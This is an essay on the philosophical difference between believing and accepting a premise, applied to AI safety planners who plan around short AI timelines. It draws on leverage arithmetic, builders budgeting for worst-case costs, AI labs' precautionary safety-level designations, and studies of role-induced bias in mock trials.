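# Planning on a high-leverage AI scenario: belief and acceptance

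## Credence, belief, acceptance and leverage

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have to plan without knowing when the most powerful systems will arrive. Some of them build their work around a scenario they think unlikely because their actions would do the most good if it came true. Philosophers would say that they accept the scenario without believing it. To accept a proposition is to choose to use it as a premise for some purpose. Whether a person can keep belief and acceptance separate over months or years of work is partly a psychological question and partly an arithmetical one.

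Suppose a planner thinks there is a 15% chance that AI systems will do all the work of AI research within two years, and an 85% chance that this will happen later. She nevertheless plans as if the early date were certain. She hires people who can start immediately, drops a student training programme that would pay off in five years, and writes a strategy around existing safety techniques. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much more good her work would do in the early scenario, and on how a year of reasoning this way affects her opinions.

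### Three attitudes to one scenario

The planner's 15% is a credence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how probable a person takes a proposition to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the usual way of measuring credences, with bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so her credence that it is open is 0.75. Likewise, the planner should pay at most $0.15 for a ticket worth $1 if the early date is right and nothing if it is wrong. Credences respond to evidence, and she cannot raise hers just by deciding to.

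Belief, as used here, means holding a proposition true outright, with no number attached. What some writers call degrees of belief are credences. The philosopher Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes beliefs as a default background from which people reason and act without stopping to consult it. On the standard picture she works from, beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence, so nobody can choose to believe something for the good it would do. Beliefs also hold in every setting. She notes that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

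Acceptance differs on each count. The planner accepts the early date when she decides to use it as a premise, which she may do for purely practical reasons, whatever her credence. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, stresses that a person can reasonably accept a proposition in one setting and not in another. The planner reasons from a two-year horizon at the office but still pays into a pension at home, because she has 85% credence that the early date is wrong. Acceptance also doesn't come in degrees, since a premise is either in the plan or out of it.

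In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Staffel sets no lower limit on how confident a person must be in a claim to accept it. A thinker can decide to treat any claim as true in her reasoning, even while aware that it may be false. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, is stricter. He imagines a defensive captain in American football who must guess the opposing quarterback's next call. The captain thinks a run up the middle is most likely and, without feeling sure of it, accepts it as the basis for lining up his players. Alston thinks the captain could not have accepted just any play, given what he knows. Alston also allows that a person may adopt a working hypothesis to guide action without accepting it. By that standard the planner, whose evidence points to later dates, probably has only a working hypothesis. Her case is interesting because she relies on something she thinks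 unlikely, so Staffel's wider sense of acceptance fits it better.

*Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* presents a different challenge to a clean split between belief and acceptance. It treats acceptance as practical, contextual and distinct from belief, but argues that acceptance rests on belief and is therefore a kind of belief. This is compatible with the planner's case. Her premise does rest on beliefs, such as the belief that work done now would matter a great deal if the early date were right, but it need not rest on a belief in the early date itself.

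Accepting what one doubts takes work, and Soter's main contribution is to describe that work. For as long as the planner accepts the premise, she has to notice each place where her real opinion would steer her thinking, block it there, and use the premise instead. Narrow premises take little effort. To accept that an unpunctual friend will turn up to lunch on time, one arrives a little early and makes no backup plans. A father who accepts his child's word in general, while believing that the child is lying, has to watch himself across their whole life together. Soter expects people to lapse towards what they really think when they are distracted or busy with something demanding, so a distracted planner would fall back on her 85%. Drift would move her towards the premise instead, so if it happens, something other than a failure of effort must explain it.

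### Two forms of drift

Drift happens when a person comes to credit a premise without new evidence for it. Her credence can rise. Asked again after a year, the planner says 40% instead of 15%, though she has learned nothing that bears on the date. She can also come to believe the premise outright. In that case she still says 15% when asked for a number, but otherwise takes the early date for granted and has stopped paying into the pension.

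A planner can suffer one without the other only if belief and credence can vary independently. Jackson argues in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence* that they can. Her example is Jim, a jealous man who cannot stop believing that his partner is unfaithful, though he admits that his evidence is thin and the probability quite low. The lottery case, which Jackson discusses in *The relationship between belief and credence*, illustrates high credence without belief. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 100 should have a credence of 0.99 that it will lose, yet many philosophers hold that she should not believe outright that it will. Similarly, the planner's credence might rise to 0.6 while she still regards the date as open.

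Some views instead define belief as credence above some threshold. On these views, a planner who gives the early date 15% could hardly believe in it unless her credence first rose. Jim is also an invented case, so he shows at most that believing something despite a low credence is possible, not how common it is. But the distinction only requires that it be possible. A planner who believes what she rates at 15% may well be irrational, as Jim is, but people can hold irrational beliefs.

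It is hard to tell from outside when acceptance has drifted into belief. Alston says that believers tend to affirm the proposition when asked, draw conclusions from it, act on it and be surprised if it proves false, among other things. He thinks people who accept a proposition have largely the same tendencies but lack the sense, when the question comes up, that it is true. Soter similarly says that someone who accepted a proposition with complete success could reason and act exactly as a believer does. The planner's conduct at work is therefore weak evidence of whether she believes the premise. It would be more telling to watch her in settings where she never adopted it, or to ask her how probable she thinks it is.

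### Leverage and the test

Leverage is how much good an action does if a given scenario is real. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some transformative level), defines it as expected impact conditional on a scenario. The note keeps leverage separate from the scenario's probability, and a sound decision has to take both into account.

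Suppose the planner must choose between two projects. Work X yields G if the early date is right and nothing otherwise. Work Y yields H if the date is later and nothing otherwise. Let c be her credence in the early date.

| | Early date (probability c) | Later date (probability 1 − c) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work X | G | 0 | cG |
| Work Y | 0 | H | (1 − c)H |

When the planner reasons from her premise, she sets c to 1. Y is then worth nothing, and X wins for any G above zero. No value of H, however large, could change her mind, because H has dropped out of the sum. If she weighs both scenarios instead, she picks X only when cG is greater than (1 − c)H, which is to say when

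G/H > (1 − c)/c.

At c = 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, so X has to do more than about 5.67 times as much good in its scenario as Y does in its own. The threshold is 19 at a credence of 0.05, 3 at 0.25, and 1 at 0.5.

Let H be 1. If G is 10, X is worth 1.5 and Y is worth 0.85, so planning from the premise leads to the same choice as the full sum, and the planner loses nothing by her shortcut. If G is 3, X is worth only 0.45 and Y is still worth 0.85, so by planning from the premise she gives up nearly half the good she could have expected to do. She cannot tell which situation she is in while she reasons from the premise, so she or someone else has to set it aside and run the test with the real credence.

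The test also applies to each decision in a plan separately. Each has its own G and H, so a premise that passes for the largest decision can fail for others. For example, the planner may be right to put her own labour into early-date work but wrong to spend her whole reserve on it. Forethought makes a similar distinction between labour and money. It thinks that, for lowering the risk of an AI takeover, direct work has its highest leverage towards the short end of a range of 2 to 10 years, and funding towards the long end.

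Drift in the planner's credence can make this test give the wrong answer. Suppose G/H is 4, below the threshold of 5.67. If her credence has risen to 0.30 without evidence, the threshold drops to 2.33 and X wrongly passes, even though her arithmetic is correct. Drift into belief doesn't change her figures, but a planner who takes the early date for granted sees no reason to do the calculation.

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes a rule, originally from Pauker and Kassirer, in which the doctor weights the outcomes of treating and not treating by the probability of disease, and treats when that probability is above the point where the two options have equal expected value. That point depends on the stakes. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat for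 malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and needs quick action, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. A doctor who starts malaria treatment on those grounds need not believe that the patient has malaria.

The medical rule counts four outcomes, including what the treatment does to someone without the disease. The planner should also count all four, because X is rarely worthless if the date turns out to be later. G is then how much better X does than Y if the date is early, and H is how much better Y does than X if it is late. One commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to short ones. If Y is worth 1 at the later date and X is worth 0.6 there, H is only 0.4,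 and G has to exceed about 2.27 instead of 5.67. The commenter offers no data, but how well the work transfers is probably the most useful thing for a planner in this position to find out.

Estimates of G are also uncertain. For work on takeover risk, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future that the reduction protects. Its two estimators put that value 29% and 54% higher if AI research becomes fully automatic by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. To match work on the 2035 scenario, work on the 2027 scenario would therefore have to reduce risk by 29% or 54% more. Forethought notes that these ratios leave out probability. If the planner gives 2027 a 15% probability and 2035 stands in for all later dates, the reduction would have to be roughly 7.3 or 8.7 times as large. Forethought also concedes that the same exercise on a different day could easily have ranked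 the short scenario highest.

X and Y need not exclude each other. A planner who can divide her effort may prefer to use decision weights, which she finds by multiplying each scenario's probability by its leverage and scaling the results to total 100%. With G at 10 and H at 1, the early date gets a weight of 64%, well above its 15% probability but well below certainty.

### Why use a premise at all

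The full calculation takes a minute with two scenarios and two projects, but real decisions have far more branches than anyone can follow. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that people with limited minds cannot avoid treating some uncertain propositions as true, meaning that they evaluate their options as they would if those propositions were given. They add that nobody can reason each time about which possibilities to ignore, because that reasoning would need shortcuts of its own.

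Staffel gives an example of how a shortcut saves effort. You want to know how likely rain is during a tennis match, but have forgotten where it is. Your credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and the chances of rain in those cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The full calculation gives 0.772. If you leave out Los Angeles and treat the other two as equally likely, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 in your head to get 0.8. During this calculation, your credence in "New York or Boston" rises from 0.96 to 1 without new evidence. This would count as drift only if you kept the higher credence afterwards.

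The shortcut works because it throws away 4% of the possibilities. The planner's premise throws away 85% of them. Someone who kept only Los Angeles would put the chance of rain at 0.1, which is hopeless. So saving effort cannot justify the planner's premise on its own, and leverage has to carry most of the weight. (Whether thinkers need outright beliefs for such shortcuts is itself in dispute. *Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) takes Ross and Schroeder as its target and argues that the appeal to beliefs fails. The planner can stay out of it, since a premise she merely accepts simplifies her reasoning too.)

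She also wants one because detailed plans need fixed points. A strategy has to name the techniques it will use and the people who will be trained in time to use them. Forethought observes that outreach to school and college students looks much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automatic by 2027 than if that happens by 2035. A strategy designed for the average of two distant dates may suit neither. Colleagues also need to share the same fixed points, or the recruiter will be hiring for a ten-year programme while the engineers build for a two-year one.

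In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney recommends that people across a field specialise in different timelines even if they all have the same credences, with staff at the leading AI developers focusing more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones. Two people who both give a scenario a 15% chance could then reasonably work from opposite premises, which would make no sense if a premise were a report of opinion. But each would also be surrounded by colleagues who share their premise and seldom have a reason to bring up the alternative.

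Builders, courtroom advocates, scientists, travellers and climate researchers have all worked from premises they chose for practical reasons, some for decades. Did they keep treating these premises as working assumptions, or did they come to think them more likely, or true, without gaining any evidence for them?

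## The builder who budgets for the highest cost

Bratman's main example is a man who plans to start a building project next month and doesn't know whether he can pay for all of it at once. He could split the work and do the second part later. His subcontractors can only give him ranges of likely costs, so he takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, adds up those figures and checks the total against his savings. If someone offered him a bet on the real total, with the prize going to the closer guess, he would not assume that every subcontractor will charge the top of the range.

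The two answers can be far apart. Suppose the carpenter quotes $40,000 to $60,000, the roofer $25,000 to $35,000, the plumber $20,000 to $30,000 and the electrician $15,000 to $25,000. The builder has $140,000 and the top figures add up to $150,000, so he splits the project. In the bet he would guess around $125,000, the middle of the combined range. If every cost is equally likely to land anywhere in its range, and none depends on the others, the total has a 1 in 48 chance of passing $140,000. He can arrange the whole job around a shortfall he thinks is about 2% likely without being confused about anything.

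Bratman makes a related point with a chair and a two-storey ladder. He thinks both are very likely to be in good condition, and he would bet on either at the same odds. He takes the chair's condition for granted when he uses it, but he checks the ladder before climbing because a fall from it would be much worse. So a person can have a high credence in something without accepting it and, like the builder, can accept something despite a low credence in it.

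Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, adapts an account of acceptance from Bratman that covers both cases. A person's beliefs and credences supply a default background for her reasoning. Accepting something means adjusting that background for one piece of reasoning, by adding a proposition she doubts or removing one she believes. The builder adds the proposition that costs will reach the top figures, and the man with the ladder removes the proposition that the ladder is sound.

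Bratman also holds that a person's beliefs should combine into one consistent picture, while acceptances in different contexts need not. The builder accepts $150,000 in his budget and would use $125,000 in the bet, and he doesn't have to reconcile the two. Within the budget, though, his figures should be consistent. If he used the top figures to decide how much to borrow and the middle ones to decide what to order, his plan would be incoherent.

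Accepting is different from supposing and from pretending. The builder could suppose that every quote came in at the top, see what would follow, and do nothing about it. He could also pretend to a contractor that he expected the worst, to get a discount, while using the middle figures in his own spreadsheet. Once he accepts the top figures, he puts them in the spreadsheet and splits the job because of them. Lennertz adds that there are limits to what anyone can accept. He can imagine that gravity doesn't apply to him, for example, but he can't make decisions on that basis.

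### The bet as a test for drift

The bet removes the builder's reason for assuming the highest cost. When he budgets, guessing $20,000 too low could leave the house without a roof, which is worse than the inconvenience of guessing $20,000 too high. In the bet, both mistakes count the same, so he gives his honest estimate.

Suppose he guesses $125,000 on the day the quotes arrive and $145,000 a month later, though no new quotes have come in. That looks like drift, since all he has done in between is work with the highest figures. Checking this would require a second person who saw the same quotes but never did the budget. If her guess has also gone up, perhaps both of them heard that timber prices were rising.

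The leverage planner can take the same test. Before she adopts her premise, she writes down what she would pay for the $1 ticket on the early date. A year later she prices the same ticket again and compares the change with the change in the price given by someone who follows the same news but works on a longer horizon. She needs the first price in writing because, if her opinion has drifted, she may well misremember where it started.

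The test works less well for the planner than for the builder. His bet pays out in a few months, in money that will still be useful to him. If the planner expects money to matter much less once AI research is automatic, she will pay less than $0.15 for the ticket even though her credence is 15%. Asking her for a probability avoids this problem, but then she loses nothing by giving a careless answer.

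Betting odds are also weak evidence about outright belief. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief: What Is It Good For?*, discusses the philosopher David Owens's case of a woman who has always heard from several sources that her ancestors made their money from slavery. She is ashamed of it, so she must believe it. Yet she can reasonably turn down a bet that pays her $1 if it is true and costs her $100 if it is false. The planner could likewise have an outright belief despite the $0.15.

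The planner's emotions might show whether she believes the scenario or only plans on it. MacFarlane follows his fellow philosopher Lara Buchak in holding that resentment requires belief, and that a high credence isn't enough. In Buchak's example, your phone disappears from a room with one man and two women in it, and statistically 98% of phone thieves are men. You can be very confident that the man took it, but you can't properly resent him on those grounds. Suppose the planner is furious with a colleague who takes a year off, and says he is "wasting half the time we have left". She can't resent him for that unless she believes there are two years left. She might only be angry that he ignores a 15% risk, so someone would have to ask her which it is, but this is one of the few signs of belief that doesn't depend on her reporting a number.

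### Builder and planner

The builder accepts his premise because underestimating the cost would be much worse for him than overestimating it. Such a difference in the consequences of error is one of five kinds of reason Bratman gives for accepting what one doesn't believe. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, lists the other four as simpler reasoning, the needs of cooperation, special relations to other people, and the preconditions of any practical reasoning.

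In theory, the planner can also appeal to the reason about error. If she neglects the early date and it turns out to be real, she loses the good she could have done, and the expected value is the same whether she calls this a loss or a missed gain. But the builder's plan still works if his premise is false, because a plan that works at the highest cost works at every lower one. If the bills come to $125,000, he has paid for a second phase he didn't need and still has most of $15,000 in the bank. No assumption about the date is safe for the planner in this way. If the date is later, which she thinks is 85% likely, the people she didn't train are still untrained. Only the work that would be useful whether the date is early or late resembles the builder's caution.

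The builder also gets invoices within months, and they replace his assumed cost with the actual one even if he never thinks to check. The planner's early date will eventually pass too, but until then nothing forces her to compare it with the evidence.

Simpler reasoning is only partly a reason for the planner to accept her premise, because the premise leaves out most of the probability. Paglieri notes that even Bratman doesn't think the simplifying cases prove that acceptance and belief are different things. Cooperation is the reason that carries over best. In Lennertz's example, you have lost your keys and your partner refuses to help look unless you grant a 25% chance that they are at your office. You would put the chance between 1% and 5%, but you need the help, so you grant the 25% and search accordingly. A planner whose funder or co-workers insist on a short horizon could reasonably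 do the same.

The example also shows that a person can accept a probability. A team whose members privately put the chance of the early date anywhere from 5% to 40% could agree to use 20% as a fixed premise in their planning. They would still weigh both dates, unlike a team that accepts the early date itself.

Loyalty to a friend may be a reason to accept something without believing it. Bratman's case is a close friend whom strong evidence connects with a terrible crime. You might take his innocence for granted when you invite people to dinner, but not if you sat on the jury. Soter (2025) argues similarly in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* that Mateo, a student whose best friend has probably cheated in an exam, should accept that she didn't, without having to believe it. She also reports studies by Cusimano and Lombrozo in which participants said that a close friend should believe more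 optimistically than the evidence allows. So people seem to want belief from their friends, and a friend who only acts the part can strike them as insincere. Nobody owes loyalty to a scenario, but if a research team comes to treat its planning horizon as a mark of commitment, its members may face the same demand. That is a guess, since the studies were about friendship, but it would be one way for a premise adopted for convenience to become an opinion.

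The soldier's case is the closest to the planner's. He doubts that he will survive the day and says so in a letter, then plans his tour of the battlefield as if he will be there for all of it. Bratman presents this assumption as a precondition of planning anything. It is also a pure case of leverage, because the tour plan is worthless if the soldier dies, however well he makes it. He therefore loses nothing by leaving that possibility out. In terms of the planner's two projects, H is zero. The planner is in this position only if nothing she does could matter at the later date, and she has no reason to think that. Even the soldier has one decision that matters if he dies, and he handles it by writing the letter before he starts planning.

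### Why not just multiply?

A person who has credences and knows the stakes seems not to need a working premise. Suppose that splitting the job adds $3,000 and that running out of money halfway would cost the builder L. At a 1 in 48 chance of running out, he should split the job only if L is more than $144,000. (This is the (1 − c)/c test again, with a threshold of 47.) If a half-finished house would cost him $40,000 in rent and repairs, the expected loss is about $830, which is less than $3,000, so he should do the whole job at once. But if he works from the premise that the job will come in at the highest cost, he splits it whatever L is.

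Expected value explains the choices about the chair and the ladder just as easily. MacFarlane describes a man called Sam who wants to cross a narrow board to get to his lunch. Lunch is worth 1 to him, and going without is worth −1. He is 99% sure he won't fall. Over a shallow ditch, where a fall is also worth −1, crossing has an expected value of 0.98 and he should go. Over a deep chasm, where a fall is worth −1,000, it has an expected value of −9.01 and he should stay. Sam is equally confident both times, so the difference in stakes explains why he should choose differently, without any appeal to what he takes for granted.

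Paglieri objects on similar grounds but without the numbers. The builder thinks very high costs are unlikely but possible, knows they would ruin him, and wants to avoid that, which explains what he does. Paglieri says it is clearer to describe him as unwilling to take the risk than as accepting that costs will be at the top. He explains the cases of the friend and the soldier the same way. On this reading the builder never holds that costs *will* be at the top, only that they *might* be, and drift would mean moving from "might" to "will".

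That explains why the builder chose a cautious budget better than it explains what he does next. In Bratman's account of planning, people with limited time make partial plans and fill them in later, and each new option has to be consistent with what they have already settled. The builder will use his budget to decide how much to borrow, when to book the roofer and whether he can afford better windows. He can't reconsider how likely different plumbing costs are every time, so he needs a single figure. "Accept" is a convenient word for how he uses that figure, even if beliefs and goals explain why he picked it.

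He may also lack a single probability to put into the formula. The 1 in 48 depends on the four costs being independent. If they all rise and fall together, because the same labour shortage affects every trade, the chance of passing $140,000 is 1 in 5, and splitting pays once L is more than $15,000. A builder who would lose $40,000 should do the job all at once if the costs are independent and split it if they move together. If he doesn't know which is true, his credence is a range from 2% to 20%.

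Lennertz starts from a puzzle by Adam Elga about credences like this. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10% and 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Taking both offers guarantees you $5. But a person who reasons from 80% when she hears the first offer and from 10% when she hears the second will refuse both, and Elga thinks that is irrational. Lennertz, building on work by Sarah Moss, replies that she has to accept some precise probability to act, and that switching between probabilities would defeat the purpose of accepting one.

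Planners can make the same mistake. Suppose a planner's credence in the early date ranges from 5% to 40%, and work X would do four times as much good if the date is early as work Y would if it is late. X is the better choice if the probability of the early date is above 20%. If she feels sceptical on the day she could fund X and worried on the day she could fund Y, she funds neither. Settling on one figure for the year would prevent that. But Lennertz thinks it is usually irrational to accept a probability outside one's own range, unless it doesn't change the answer or a partner insists on it. By his argument, she could plan on 30% but not on certainty.

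Another reply is that acceptance saves effort, and MacFarlane has a good objection to it. Sam may treat it as true that he will get across the board, but he has to drop this when he notices that the ditch is a chasm. To notice in time that this matters, he must already be tracking how likely he is to fall and how bad a fall would be. MacFarlane compares him to a parent who lets a teenager drive but must stay ready to take over. She saves no effort, because she has to do everything she would do if she were driving.

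This counts heavily against premises that need constant supervision, but less against the builder's. He can check his assumption at fixed points, such as when a quote changes or before he signs a contract, and ignore it in between. The planner could check hers every quarter, which is far less work than doing the calculation for each decision. Something important might change between checks, though, and for someone crossing a chasm, missing one change can be fatal.

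Acceptance and multiplication are also less opposed than the objection implies. In formal models of contextual acceptance, a person can deliberately shift the probabilities she uses in one setting and then calculate with the shifted numbers. The builder gives the top figures a probability of 1 in his budget and a low probability everywhere else. In these models, a person who makes many such adjustments across settings may also end up with different beliefs as a side effect. A planner accumulates adjustments this way when she carries the early date from her hiring plan into her fundraising, then her reading and then her conversations with friends.

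MacFarlane gives up on the idea that outright belief helps an individual choose well. He thinks credences do that better, and that people need beliefs because acting together requires giving each other reasons. His claim is about belief, but it also supports the shared fixed points that the planner's staff need, since people who each worked out expected values privately would have no common reasons to offer.

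### Treating a model as dangerous without knowing that it is

AI companies have made decisions much like the builder's. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish policies that require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, but their tests don't always show clearly whether a model can do them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the announcement, reports that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could give such help, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon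 scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as without it. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional.

Anthropic gave practical reasons of the kind Bratman describes. Tests take longer to give a clear answer as models get closer to a threshold, and applying protections early makes releases simpler and gives the company time to improve those protections. Its acceptance was also narrow, since it only made the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal and blocked a small set of weapons-related requests. It said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

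OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own computer. In the system card, the safety report published with a model, the company said it would treat the launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses that label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and it said it had no definitive evidence that this one could. In February 2026 it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had that capability.

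Relying on these premises errs on the safe side, as the builder's high budget does. Safeguards strong enough for a dangerous model are also strong enough for a harmless one. If the companies were wrong, they spent engineering time they could have used elsewhere and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers. These losses are real but limited, and the companies can reverse them.

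Anthropic's wording is closer to the ladder example than to the builder's budget. The company stopped taking it for granted that Opus 4 was below the threshold, which doesn't commit it to treating as true that the model was above it. OpenAI's phrase, treating a model as High, is closer to the builder's use of the highest figures. Both approaches lead to the same safeguards. But people who talk every day about a "High" model can more easily drift into believing that it is High than people who have only stopped assuming that a model is safe, because the label gives them a specific claim to believe. Outsiders who hear only the label won't know that it began as a precaution.

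Nobody outside the companies can check whether they have come to believe what they first only assumed for planning, because none of these announcements gives a probability that the model had crossed the threshold. If each evaluator had written one down on the day of the decision, someone could ask them again a year later and compare the answers. A builder also learns the actual cost from invoices, but the companies get no equivalent. Settling whether Opus 4 was over the threshold would have taken more study, and by August 2025 Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Opus 4.1, under the same protections. That same month OpenAI released GPT-5, treated it as High in biology and chemistry, and repeated that it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. OpenAI was still describing its premise as a premise, but it repeated the sentence almost word for word from the previous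 system card, so the sentence is weak evidence of what the people behind it had come to think.

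## Lawyers and debaters who argue an assigned side

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who distinguished belief from acceptance a few years before Bratman did, used a lawyer as one of his examples. A defence lawyer may accept that his client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, and build the whole defence on it, while privately thinking that the client did it. In the article *Belief and Acceptance* (1989) and the book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen describes accepting a proposition as adopting a policy of using it as a premise when working out what to do or think in some context, whether or not one feels that it is true. He describes belief as a disposition to feel that a proposition is true when one considers it.

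This is why he counts acceptance as voluntary and belief as involuntary. The lawyer can choose a policy but can't choose to feel that the client is innocent. At most, the lawyer can do things that might bring on that feeling, such as spending time with people who are sure of it.

If a person accepts several premises and sees that together they entail something else, she has to accept that too, because she can't reason from the premises and refuse to reason from what follows. Philosophers say that acceptance is closed under deduction. Belief need not be, since an author who has checked every sentence in her book can believe each one and still believe that the book contains a mistake.

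*Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) uses a mock theft case in which defence counsel can accept a conclusion without believing it. Hans is accused of taking €5,200 from his firm's safe. The safe's clock recorded an opening at 7:14 pm, and a camera filmed a white car like his leaving at 7:17. A manager testifies that she saw Hans at a school across town at 8:00, and that the drive takes 45 to 50 minutes. If counsel accepts both statements exactly as she gave them, he has to argue that Hans left by 7:15 and that the car on the film belongs to someone else. But this argument needs both statements to be right to within two minutes. Suppose counsel gives each a 0.7 chance of being that exact, and the two are independent. He thinks each is more likely right than wrong, yet the chance that both are right is only 0.49. So he can believe each statement without believing what follows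 from the two together.

The planner makes the same kind of commitment when she accepts a single premise, and a larger one if she accepts several premises about AI. Once she accepts the early date, she has to accept that students who need five years of training will finish too late, however likely she thinks they are to finish in time.

Cohen's example of the lawyer implies a prediction, though he used it to draw a distinction and ran no experiments. If acceptance is a policy and belief is a response to evidence, a competent advocate should be able to argue for a client's innocence for weeks and still give the same opinion he would have given without the job. A few lapses wouldn't count against this prediction, but it would be in doubt if trained advocates regularly drifted toward believing their assigned side.

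### Sides drawn by chance

Practising lawyers are a poor test of whether arguing a side changes what people believe, because they choose their field, their firm, their side and often their clients. A defence lawyer who thinks most defendants are innocent may have thought so before she took up the work. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues asked 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial to name the minimum outcome they would count as a win. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, 44% of the outcomes fell short of that minimum. Nobody can tell from such figures whether the work changed the lawyers' opinions or whether optimistic people took the cases.

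Random assignment removes the problem because the two groups arguing a case should start with the same opinions on average. If each group then tends to favour its own side, the role must be the cause. The difference also shows that somebody is wrong, since a case has only one true probability of succeeding.

Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students at four American law schools over two years, after the students had argued mock appeals in moot court competitions. The students overwhelmingly thought that the legal merits favoured the side they had happened to represent. They had spent a median of more than 30 hours on the case, over several weeks. Baratz (2013), in *Attorneys Beware*, a law student's summary of the study, reports that students who had put in more time were no more biased.

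Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, shortened the time in an assigned role to under an hour. He had 391 students at two leading law schools argue a real insider-trading case, *United States v. Newman*, as if before the Supreme Court. They worked in groups of three, with one student arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one playing a justice. Most of them had 15 to 30 minutes to read about 1,200 words and then ten minutes to argue. Afterwards, about 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices.

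The 30-point gap has a margin of error of 11 points either way. In the first semester, students received their roles five days ahead and the gap was 29 points, so here too the longer exposure made no visible difference. However, Spamann didn't randomise the timing, and that group also read different materials. The effect of a role seems to appear almost at once and stay about the same size, at least over a few weeks.

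The same figures also give Cohen some support. Half of the students who argued for the government told Spamann that it would lose, a few minutes after arguing that it should win. As Spamann points out, a gap of 30 points is consistent with 70% of the students being unaffected by their role. Many of them may have done what Cohen's lawyer does. But a prediction about the Court is only an indirect measure of what a student thinks of the argument, because a student can expect the Court to get the law wrong.

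### Paying people to be right

An advocate who still favours her own side after the argument might be loyal, or might not be trying very hard to answer accurately. Engel and Glöckner tried to rule out both explanations by paying for accurate predictions. They had students in Bonn play interns for the prosecution or the defence in the case of Hans, and gave them all the same evidence and 20 minutes to sketch a pleading. The students then predicted the verdict. In the first two experiments, Engel and Glöckner asked them to assume that the pleading had no influence on the decision, so a slanted prediction could not help their side. In the third, the students stayed in their roles and went on to negotiate a plea bargain. Four judges at a regional court had read the file, and three would have convicted.

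| Experiment | Participants | Reward for a correct prediction | Prosecution interns predicting conviction | Defence interns predicting conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | €5 | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 92 | €100, paid in one case out of ten | 56% | 40% |
| 3 | 29 | No money, but accuracy would help their side in a plea bargain | 46% | 37% |

The bias persisted despite each attempt to remove it, but each experiment is statistically weak by itself. The first gap is significant only if one counts just differences in the expected direction. The second narrowly misses significance even then, unless one drops seven participants whose own verdict differed from the one they predicted. Together, the first two experiments give 61% against 47%, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 40. The third had too few participants to reveal much about predictions, but it did show a large gap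 in plea bargaining. Prosecution interns demanded an average of 70 days' fines and defence interns offered 18, although Engel and Glöckner had told them that extreme figures would hurt their own side.

The larger reward was also less generous than it looks, since a one-in-ten chance of €100 is worth €10 on average, twice the first experiment's €5. Participants did take it seriously, spending about 40 seconds on the prediction instead of about 24. In the first experiment, participants who took longer than the median showed no gap between the two sides, and the second experiment had a similar pattern. Either thinking for longer removes some of the bias, or less biased people find the question harder and take longer over it. Engel and Glöckner measured how long people took but didn't control it, so they can't tell which.

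They also examined how the role had its effect. Participants on both sides looked up the evidence about equally often, so the interns weren't just avoiding whatever hurt their case. But they changed how much weight they gave it. Before and after the trial, participants rated how much they trusted various kinds of evidence on a scale from −500 to 500. The first time, the evidence appeared in everyday stories, such as one about a bystander who is 95% sure that he saw a particular person bring flowers to a colleague. By the end, prosecution interns had lowered their ratings of the evidence for Hans's innocence by an average of 125 points, and defence interns had lowered their ratings of the evidence for his guilt by 55. Neither group changed its ratings of the evidence for its own side by more than 16 points.

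Closure under deduction may help explain this pattern. Counsel who accepts that Hans is innocent, and that he was already driving to the school, must also accept that the technician who saw him hurry out of the accounts office was mistaken. That commitment applies within the argument, but the interns gave evidence like the technician's less weight even after they had finished their pleadings. However, participants gave their second ratings after predicting the verdict, so some may have adjusted the ratings to fit their prediction.

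### Debaters before and after the debate

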